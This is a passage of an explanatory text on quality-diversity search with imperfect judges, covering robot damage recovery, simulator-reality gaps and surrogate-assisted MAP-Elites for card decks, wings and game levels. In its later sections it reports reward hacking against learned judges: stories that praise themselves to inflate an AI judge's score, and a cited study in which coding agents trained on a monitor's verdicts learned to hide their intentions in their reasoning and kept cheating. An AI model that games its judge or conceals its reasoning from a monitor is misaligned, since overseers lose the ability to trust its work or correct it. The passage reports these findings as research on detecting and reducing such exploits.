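Here $\hat f(x)$ is the simulated score of gait $x$, and $\mu(x)$ is its corrected prediction. The lists $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ hold the real and simulated scores of the gaits tested so far. The list $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each tested gait, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for noise. Similarity depends on the descriptor, so gaits that use the legs in similar proportions share most of a correction.

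After a single trial, the formula is almost the same as multiplying the difference between the real and simulated scores by the similarity and adding the result. Suppose an archive contains three gaits, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and C is unlike either. The speeds, in metres per second, are invented.

| Gait | Simulated speed | Prediction after testing A | Prediction after testing C |
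|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The robot tries A first because A has the highest prediction, but A reaches only 0.10. That is 0.30 below its simulated speed, so B's prediction falls by half that amount. The robot therefore skips B and tries C, which reaches 0.30. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best remaining prediction, as C does.

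The full method also gives a small bonus to gaits whose predictions are uncertain. With the settings used on the six-legged robot, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the archive.

The real measurements needed a safeguard too. The robot estimated its distance with a camera, and the estimate could be wrong by several metres when the robot flipped over. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero; otherwise, falling over might have been scored as the fastest gait.

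### Recovery on the physical robot

Cully and colleagues ran the method 40 times in each of six conditions, using eight separately built archives. They compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. These are the speeds in metres per second, with medians for the gaits from the archive:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait from the archive |
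|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials, even though the simulator had modelled exactly this robot. This suggests that the gait with the highest simulated score often performed worse in reality than in simulation.

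The speeds suggest the same conclusion. Halfway through the usual budget, the best simulated gait reached about 0.40 metres per second, but the undamaged robot's median speed was 0.32. The stopping rule may explain part of the difference, because it accepts a good gait even if a better one exists.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cully and colleagues compared it with five alternatives. They did this in simulation, because so many trials would have taken months and repeatedly broken the robot. Each test removed one leg, and the table gives the median speed of the best gait found:

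| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the archive, without the simulated scores | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient, no archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Bayesian optimisation uses a model of the results so far to choose each trial, and policy gradient repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that seems to help. Without an archive, neither found a working gait within 17 trials. Even choosing at random from the archive did far better.

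This comparison shows the value of preparation more clearly than that of diversity. The archive took 40 million simulated evaluations to build, while the two methods without one started from scratch. Cully and colleagues did not test a single-objective search with the same simulated budget. It could also have supplied thousands of fast gaits, though they might all have relied on the leg that was lost.

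The comparison also left out most of the reality gap, because it tested the gaits in the same simulator used to build the archive, with a leg removed and noise added for the tests.

They did run one comparison on a physical machine, an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The archive held more than 11,000 arm positions, one for each small area the gripper could reach. In 12 of 14 damage conditions, every run with the archive brought the gripper within five centimetres of the bin's centre, and the median run took fewer than 11 trials. Bayesian optimisation without the archive usually failed to get that close within its limit of about 30 trials.

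In the other two conditions, the method succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The other runs failed because the movements needed after the damage were too different from anything in the archive. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the simple descriptor, which recorded only where the gripper ended up.

### Alternatives, not protection from simulator error

While building the archive for the robot arm, MAP-Elites used a quality score that favoured positions in which the joints bent by similar amounts. The robot did not use this score after the archive was complete. Once damaged, it chose positions by their distance from the bin. The archive helped because it offered many different ways to place the gripper, even though MAP-Elites had not selected any of them for coping with damage.

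The simulated scores were informative, since the six-legged robot reached 0.26 metres per second with them and 0.20 without. But each cell of the archive held the gait that scored highest in simulation, so any cell could contain a gait that the simulator overrated. Real trials showed which gaits failed, and the robot could then try others from the archive.

The benefit depends on how much the elites' failures have in common. Suppose each gait has an independent 30% chance of working on the damaged robot. The chance that at least one of eight works is

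$$1-(1-0.3)^8 \approx 94\%$$

If the simulator instead made a single error that ruined every gait, such as simulating far too much grip between the feet and the floor, eight trials would be no better than one. Intelligent Trial and Error works best between these extremes, when similar gaits fail together, so that one trial rules out many of them, but some very different gaits still work.

A learned judge could replace the simulator in this arrangement if there were a trustworthy outside check for a few elites. For stories, readers would rate one elite. If they rated it poorly, the algorithm would lower its predictions for similar stories and try a different kind. But if every cell held a story containing praise of itself, the archive would contain no good alternative.

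Later research has questioned how well the method generalises. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) objects that it depends heavily on an archive computed in advance for one robot, which may not cover every kind of damage or change in the environment. Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, tested two archive sizes, checked the gaits on a physical robot and concluded that size was critical to how well the robot adapted. Even so, *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (2025) notes that earlier research on evolving gaits had largely ignored adaptation to damage.

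### Making agreement with reality part of the search

Intelligent Trial and Error leaves the simulator's errors in the archive and deals with them afterwards. An older method tries to keep them out. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the transferability approach, which gives the search information about where the simulator is unreliable. It has three parts:

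1. Run a few controllers on the physical robot and measure how differently each behaves there and in simulation.
2. Train a model to predict this difference for controllers that have not had a real trial.
3. Search for controllers that score well in simulation and have a small predicted difference.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) describes an early test on a four-legged robot. With a controller optimised only in simulation, the physical robot walked a much shorter distance than the simulated one. The transferability approach used 11 physical tests and 200,000 simulated evaluations to find a controller that took the robot nearly as far in reality as in simulation.

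Rewarding agreement between simulation and reality has a loophole, because a robot that stands still behaves the same in both. The search must therefore also reward doing the task. An archive helps if its descriptor is the robot's final position, since standing still can then fill only one cell.

Cully and Mouret built such an archive for a six-legged robot. Together, its controllers were meant to take the robot to as many different points as possible, each within three seconds. The quality score measured the error between the direction the robot faced at the end and the direction it should face after following a circular path to that point. Smaller errors scored better because they made it easier for the robot to begin its next movement.

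Every 50 rounds, the algorithm picked a controller at random and the robot ran it. The distance between the real and simulated endpoints helped train the model that predicted disagreement from the simulated pattern of foot contacts.

These predictions also affected which controllers stayed in the archive. If the predicted disagreement was above a threshold, a new controller could replace its nearest neighbour in the archive only by having a smaller one. Below the threshold, it could also win on quality. Suppose the threshold is 10 centimetres and these controllers, with invented values, all finish near the same point:

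| Controller | Error in final direction | Predicted disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2° | 30 cm | already in the archive |
| B | 10° | 20 cm | replaces A |
| C | 15° | 5 cm | replaces B |
| D | 3° | 8 cm | replaces C |

Standard MAP-Elites would have kept A, which has the best simulated quality. Here, B and C replace it despite their worse quality because the model predicts less disagreement for their simulated endpoints. D is then chosen for its quality, since its predicted disagreement is below the threshold.

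Cully and Mouret report that a few dozen short experiments on the robot were enough to learn controllers for every point in its reachable space. Diversity made these experiments more useful because a result for one controller improved the predictions for many others.

They also compared the archive with separate searches for 100 target points, but only in simulation and with the transferability part switched off. After 100,000 evaluations, the archive covered about twice the area that the separate searches did. This shows that evolving many behaviours together saves time, but the comparison did not test whether an archive reduces simulator error.

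The predictor of disagreement is also a trained model, and the search favours controllers that it rates well. A controller could therefore survive because the predictor was wrong about it. New physical trials can improve the predictor during the search, much as retraining can improve a surrogate model. But with so few trials, a rare error in either the simulator or the predictor could easily go unnoticed.

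More recent work shows that simulator exploits extend beyond evolved gaits. Dharna and colleagues report that systems trained by reinforcement learning are especially prone to breaking their developers' intended constraints. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation controllers that took shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross.

A more detailed simulator may not solve the problem. The same paper cites evidence, which it calls counter-intuitive, that less realistic simulation can make navigation work better on real robots. This may be because a simpler simulator has fewer inaccurate details for a controller to depend on. Another common approach is to randomly vary the simulator's physics and appearance so that a controller cannot rely on one setting. An error shared by every version would remain, and finding it would require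 a trial on the robot.

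## Checking the winners and retraining the judge

Researchers can evaluate an archive's elites by a more reliable method, add the results to the judge's training data and search again. An archive full of exploits can then help correct the judge, because each exploit is an example that the judge got wrong. Most of the evidence comes from surrogate models, because the slow evaluation they stand in for is still available to check them.

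### Building card decks with a predictor

Hearthstone is an online card game in which each player brings a deck of 30 cards. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) searched for strong decks that play in different ways. Luck has a large effect on any single game, so they needed 200 games to evaluate each deck, which a program played in a simulator against six fixed opposing decks. The score was the average difference in the two players' health at the end, and the descriptor was the average game length and the average number of cards in hand.

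They trained a small neural network to predict all three numbers from the list of cards, so a learned judge supplied both the score and the cell. The method works as follows:

1. Play 200 games with each of 100 random decks and train the network on the results.
2. Starting from an empty archive, run MAP-Elites for a million steps using only the network's predictions.
3. Play 200 games with every elite in this predicted archive.
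4. Enter those decks in a second archive, which uses only measured results.
5. Add the results to the training data, retrain the network and go back to step 2, until 10,000 decks have been played.

The second archive, the measured one, is the output. A deck that the network overrates can win a cell in the predicted archive, but its inflated score doesn't carry over to the measured archive. Testing the deck takes 200 games, and the deck then becomes a training example. Zhang and colleagues expected the early rounds to produce mostly overrated decks, and the later rounds to produce more good ones as the network improved.

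They compared the method with three others, running each five times:

| Method | Measured QD score | Cells filled | Best health difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a predictor | 136.9 | 14.4% | 15.7 |
| Neural network trained only beforehand | 194.9 | 21.6% | 18.7 |
| Linear model, retrained during the search | 276.2 | 27.9% | 20.1 |
| Neural network, retrained during the search | 338.5 | 31.9% | 22.3 |

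The network trained only before the search had learned from 10,000 random decks. The retrained linear model was much cruder but still had a higher QD score. In this case, training on examples from the search mattered more than the judge's sophistication.

Zhang and colleagues also reused the network from a finished run in a new search, without training it further. This did better than the original method, although the comparison is unequal because training the network had already taken a full run's worth of games. A network trained from scratch on the first run's data did about as well. The benefit therefore came from the examples the search had collected, not from changes in the network during the search.

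Even the fully trained network's predictions of the health difference, which ranges from −30 to 30, were typically off by about 4 points. When Zhang and colleagues searched against the network again and played the resulting elites, only 3% of the decks landed in their predicted cells, and the average deck landed about two and a half cells away. After the decks were sorted by measured results, 44% kept a place in the archive. The network was good enough for finding candidates, but an archive based only on its predictions would have been misleading.

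Starting each predicted archive from empty also helped. When they carried it over between rounds, the QD score and coverage fell. They attribute the benefit to each fresh search leaving different gaps, which other searches fill. An archive carried over could also preserve exploits of earlier, less accurate versions of the network.

The measured results were also limited because the same program played every deck. A deck that happened to suit the program's style of play would have scored well in both archives.

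### Testing where the model is unsure

Testing every elite is impractical when one test takes hours. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) used the model's uncertainty to choose which designs to test. The task was to find wing cross-sections with low drag, without losing lift or changing the area. The search sorted designs into 625 cells by the height and position of the wing's highest point. Both follow directly from the shape, so only the score could be wrong.

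Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, a model that returns a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is larger for designs unlike those already tested. In each cell, MAP-Elites looked for the design with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of uncertainty. Suppose $\kappa = 1$, and one design has a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while another has a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 2. The second design wins, by 9 to 8.5. If a test shows that its score is really 3, the model also lowers its predictions for similar designs.

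This rule favours designs whose predicted scores are uncertain, and exploits are likely among them. That does no harm at this stage, because the algorithm uses this archive only to decide what to test. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) explains that choosing by predicted score alone is "too greedy" and settles on local optima, while choosing by uncertainty alone wastes tests on poor designs.

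The algorithm began with 50 simulated designs. It then simulated ten more at a time, taken from cells spread evenly over the grid, and rebuilt the model after each batch. After 1,000 simulations, it ran MAP-Elites once more with $\kappa = 0$ to produce an archive of the designs it predicted to be best.

These designs were better than those that plain MAP-Elites found with 100,000 simulations. A standard single-objective optimiser needed about 1,000 simulations to find a near-optimal design for one cell, whereas this method used the same number to find designs of similar quality for all 577 reachable cells. Gaier and colleagues also found that the surrogate method took less computing time. It found its designs in 30 minutes, while plain MAP-Elites spent 6.5 hours on simulations and still produced much worse designs.

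The final archive contained predictions rather than measurements, so Gaier and colleagues simulated all of its designs afterwards. More than 90% of the drag predictions and more than 80% of the lift predictions were within 5% of the simulated values. In nearly half the cells, the design performed within 5% of the best known design. The drag errors were concentrated where the simulator often failed to produce valid results, so extra tests there might not have helped.

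Choosing which designs to test by both predicted score and uncertainty made the model about ten times as accurate on the best designs as testing an even spread. Using either alone gave a smaller improvement. Gaier and colleagues say it is unclear how much the extra accuracy matters.

The method depends on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. AlexNet's confidence could not have been used for this, because it exceeded 99% for patterns unlike any photograph. A Gaussian process is better suited, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of tests and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand.

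### Fifty checks for a thousand elites

In the earlier example, the 95 highest-scoring elites in an archive of 1,000 are exploits. Suppose the elites are stories and there is enough money to have readers check 50 of them. Suppose also that the exploits use three tricks: the 70 highest scorers contain praise for themselves, the next 20 are padded with repetition, and the next five contain invented quotations.

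One option is to check the 50 highest scorers. Another is to divide the grid into 50 blocks of 20 neighbouring cells and check one random story from each. If the tricks are scattered over the grid, the second option gives roughly the same results as a random sample:

| | Top 50 by score | One story per block |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits found | 50 | about 5 |
| Good stories confirmed | 0 | about 45 |
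| Chance of finding self-praise | 100% | 98% |
| Chance of finding padding | 0% | 65% |
| Chance of finding invented quotations | 0% | 23% |

Only the spread sample can estimate the share of exploits in the archive. Its estimate would average 9.5%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It is also more likely to find a trick confined to one part of the grid. If padding filled a whole block, a check in every block would be certain to find it.

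The better option for retraining depends on how many examples of a trick the judge needs. If one example is enough to eliminate a trick, checking the top 50 leaves 25 exploits, while the spread sample leaves about 13 on average. If the judge needs ten examples, checking the top 50 still eliminates self-praise, but the spread sample has less than a 1% chance of eliminating even that.

Good stories matter too, because a judge retrained only on exploits might learn to reject a whole style. AlexNet, for example, learned to class most recognisable evolved pictures as fooling images.

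Checking in several rounds can do better than either option. If the researchers check the top ten stories and retrain the judge, self-praising stories lose their high scores and padded ones move to the top. The researchers then find the padding in a second round of ten and the invented quotations in a third, which leaves 20 checks for a spread sample. This works only if each retraining succeeds and the new searches find no new tricks.

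Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, tested whether frequent retraining helps. They used a predictor to search for mazes and Super Mario levels that would produce varied behaviour in game-playing programs. They then checked elites by having the programs play them, and compared checking every elite in each round with checking one random elite per block. With the same total number of checks on mazes, the block method allowed about 220 rounds of retraining instead of six or seven.

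| Elites checked in each round | Mazes, measured QD score | Mario levels, measured QD score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14,568 | 2,045 |
| All, with longer training per round | 14,936 | 1,680 |
| One per block | 16,447 | 4,362 |
| Random sample of about the same size | 15,974 | 4,370 |

Longer training did not close the gap, so most of the gain came from correcting the predictor more often. Spreading the checks evenly was only slightly better than random sampling on mazes and made no clear difference on Mario levels. Bhatt and colleagues did not test a version that checked only the highest scorers.

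Checking every elite was also wasteful, because many that the predictor had put in separate cells belonged in the same cell. In one maze archive, only 47% of the elites ended up in different cells after checking, compared with 97% of those chosen by block.

A rarely corrected predictor can be worse than no predictor. On Mario levels, a search that combined a simpler predictor with checking every elite had a significantly lower QD score than a search with no predictor.

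### Comparing two solutions instead of scoring each

A judge may stop distinguishing between solutions once they all score near the maximum. The yes/no score in the story search can be written as

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}}$$

A story with $u = 6$ scores 0.9975 and one with $u = 8$ scores 0.9997. If small changes in the prompt's wording shift scores by 0.005, that difference of 0.0022 is too small to detect. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, both would get a 10, and MAP-Elites would keep whichever came first.

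A pairwise judge sees both stories and picks the better one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe such choices, the probability that it prefers story $b$ to story $a$ is

$$P(b \text{ beats } a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_b-u_a)}}$$

Here $u$ is the judge's estimate of a story's strength. With values of 6 and 8, the stronger story wins 88% of the time, as it would with values of 0 and 2. The win rate depends only on the difference between the two values, so the judge can still separate two stories when both are near the top of an absolute scale.

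A comparison also asks which story is better, whereas the yes/no question asked only whether each one qualified.

Pairwise judging fits easily into MAP-Elites, where every contest for a cell is already between two solutions. But the first story to enter an empty cell has no opponent, so its quality is untested. The archive's QD score also can't be calculated unless another method scores the stories. And the judge's preferences may be circular. If it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, the stories in a cell can keep replacing one another without getting better.

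Judging stories by comparison does not remove a consistent bias. If self-praise adds 3 to a story's apparent strength, a self-praising story beats an equally good honest one 95% of the time. Dharna and colleagues relay a researcher's account of a safety-testing archive that filled with cases its scoring model had misjudged. In that account, a comparison judge proved more resilient, but they give no measurements.

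### Adding judges and updating them

A second judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose a search uses the lower of two judges' scores, and one in five exploits of the first judge also fools the second. The rate of exploits then falls from 1 in 1,000 candidates to 1 in 5,000. In the earlier model with 1,000 cells, this has the following effect:

| Candidates per cell | Exploits among the elites, one judge | Exploits among the elites, two judges |
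|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 181 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 632 |

The second judge delays the problem, but it returns when the search runs five times as long. The second judge adds no protection if the two share all their errors, which is most likely when one learned from the other's verdicts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a reward based on an AI model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots. It also cites evidence that groups of reward models substantially reduce overoptimisation.

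A judge kept out of the score remains an outside check, like the GPT model that revealed the loss of variety in maths solutions. The survey cites a 2025 experiment on coding agents in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When training included the monitor's verdicts, the agents learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

A more capable judge is not necessarily harder to exploit. In other experiments the survey cites, judges that reasoned before scoring did better on validation tests than judges that scored without reasoning, but this advantage shrank and often reversed during optimisation.

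Some recent training methods update the judge alongside the model it judges. In self-rewarding systems, one model both writes and grades the answers. This keeps the judge's training data close to the current answers, but according to the survey, the model can settle on the same shortcuts in both roles if it has no outside information. In one system the survey cites, rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge, so human preference data was still necessary.

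Another approach trains the judge and the model as opponents. The judge learns to resist the model's current exploits, and the model then searches for new ones. According to the survey, this doesn't require new human labels at every step. When researchers retrain a judge on new human feedback, the benefit depends on how they update it and which earlier data they keep.

These studies did not use archives. An archive could supply more varied examples for each update, as one did for the card decks, but the updates would still need a source of truth other than the judge.

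### When retraining cannot help

A simulator supplied thousands of measurements for the decks and wings, but stories need human readers. Zhang and colleagues tested 10,000 decks. Testing as many stories, with two readers for each, would take 20,000 readings.

The amount of checking needed also depends on the type of error. One reader can probably recognise a story that only praises itself, so a few dozen checks might be enough to correct that error. Detecting that the judge slightly overrates a certain style takes more readers. If readers' ratings of a story have a standard deviation of 1 point, reducing the standard error of their average to 0.25 takes 16 readers per story. Retraining is therefore more likely to remove crude exploits than subtle ones.

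Even with enough measurements, a judge cannot learn to distinguish a good solution from an exploit if the two look identical in its input. Zhang and colleagues' network received only the number of copies of each card, not the card's cost or text, so it had to learn each card's value from game results. They suggest that adding this information could help the network generalise to new cards.

The information may also be present but hard to use. Bhatt and colleagues had their predictor first estimate a map of how often the game-playing program would visit each square, then use it to predict the program's behaviour. With one elite checked per block, this cut the average error in predicted path length through a maze from 151.5 steps to 96.6. It did not improve predictions of how often Mario would jump, where the average error was 7.2 jumps with the map and 6.5 without it. They point out that the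 map doesn't record the order of visits. A tiny change to a level can also turn one successful jump into many failed attempts, so nearly identical levels may need very different predictions.
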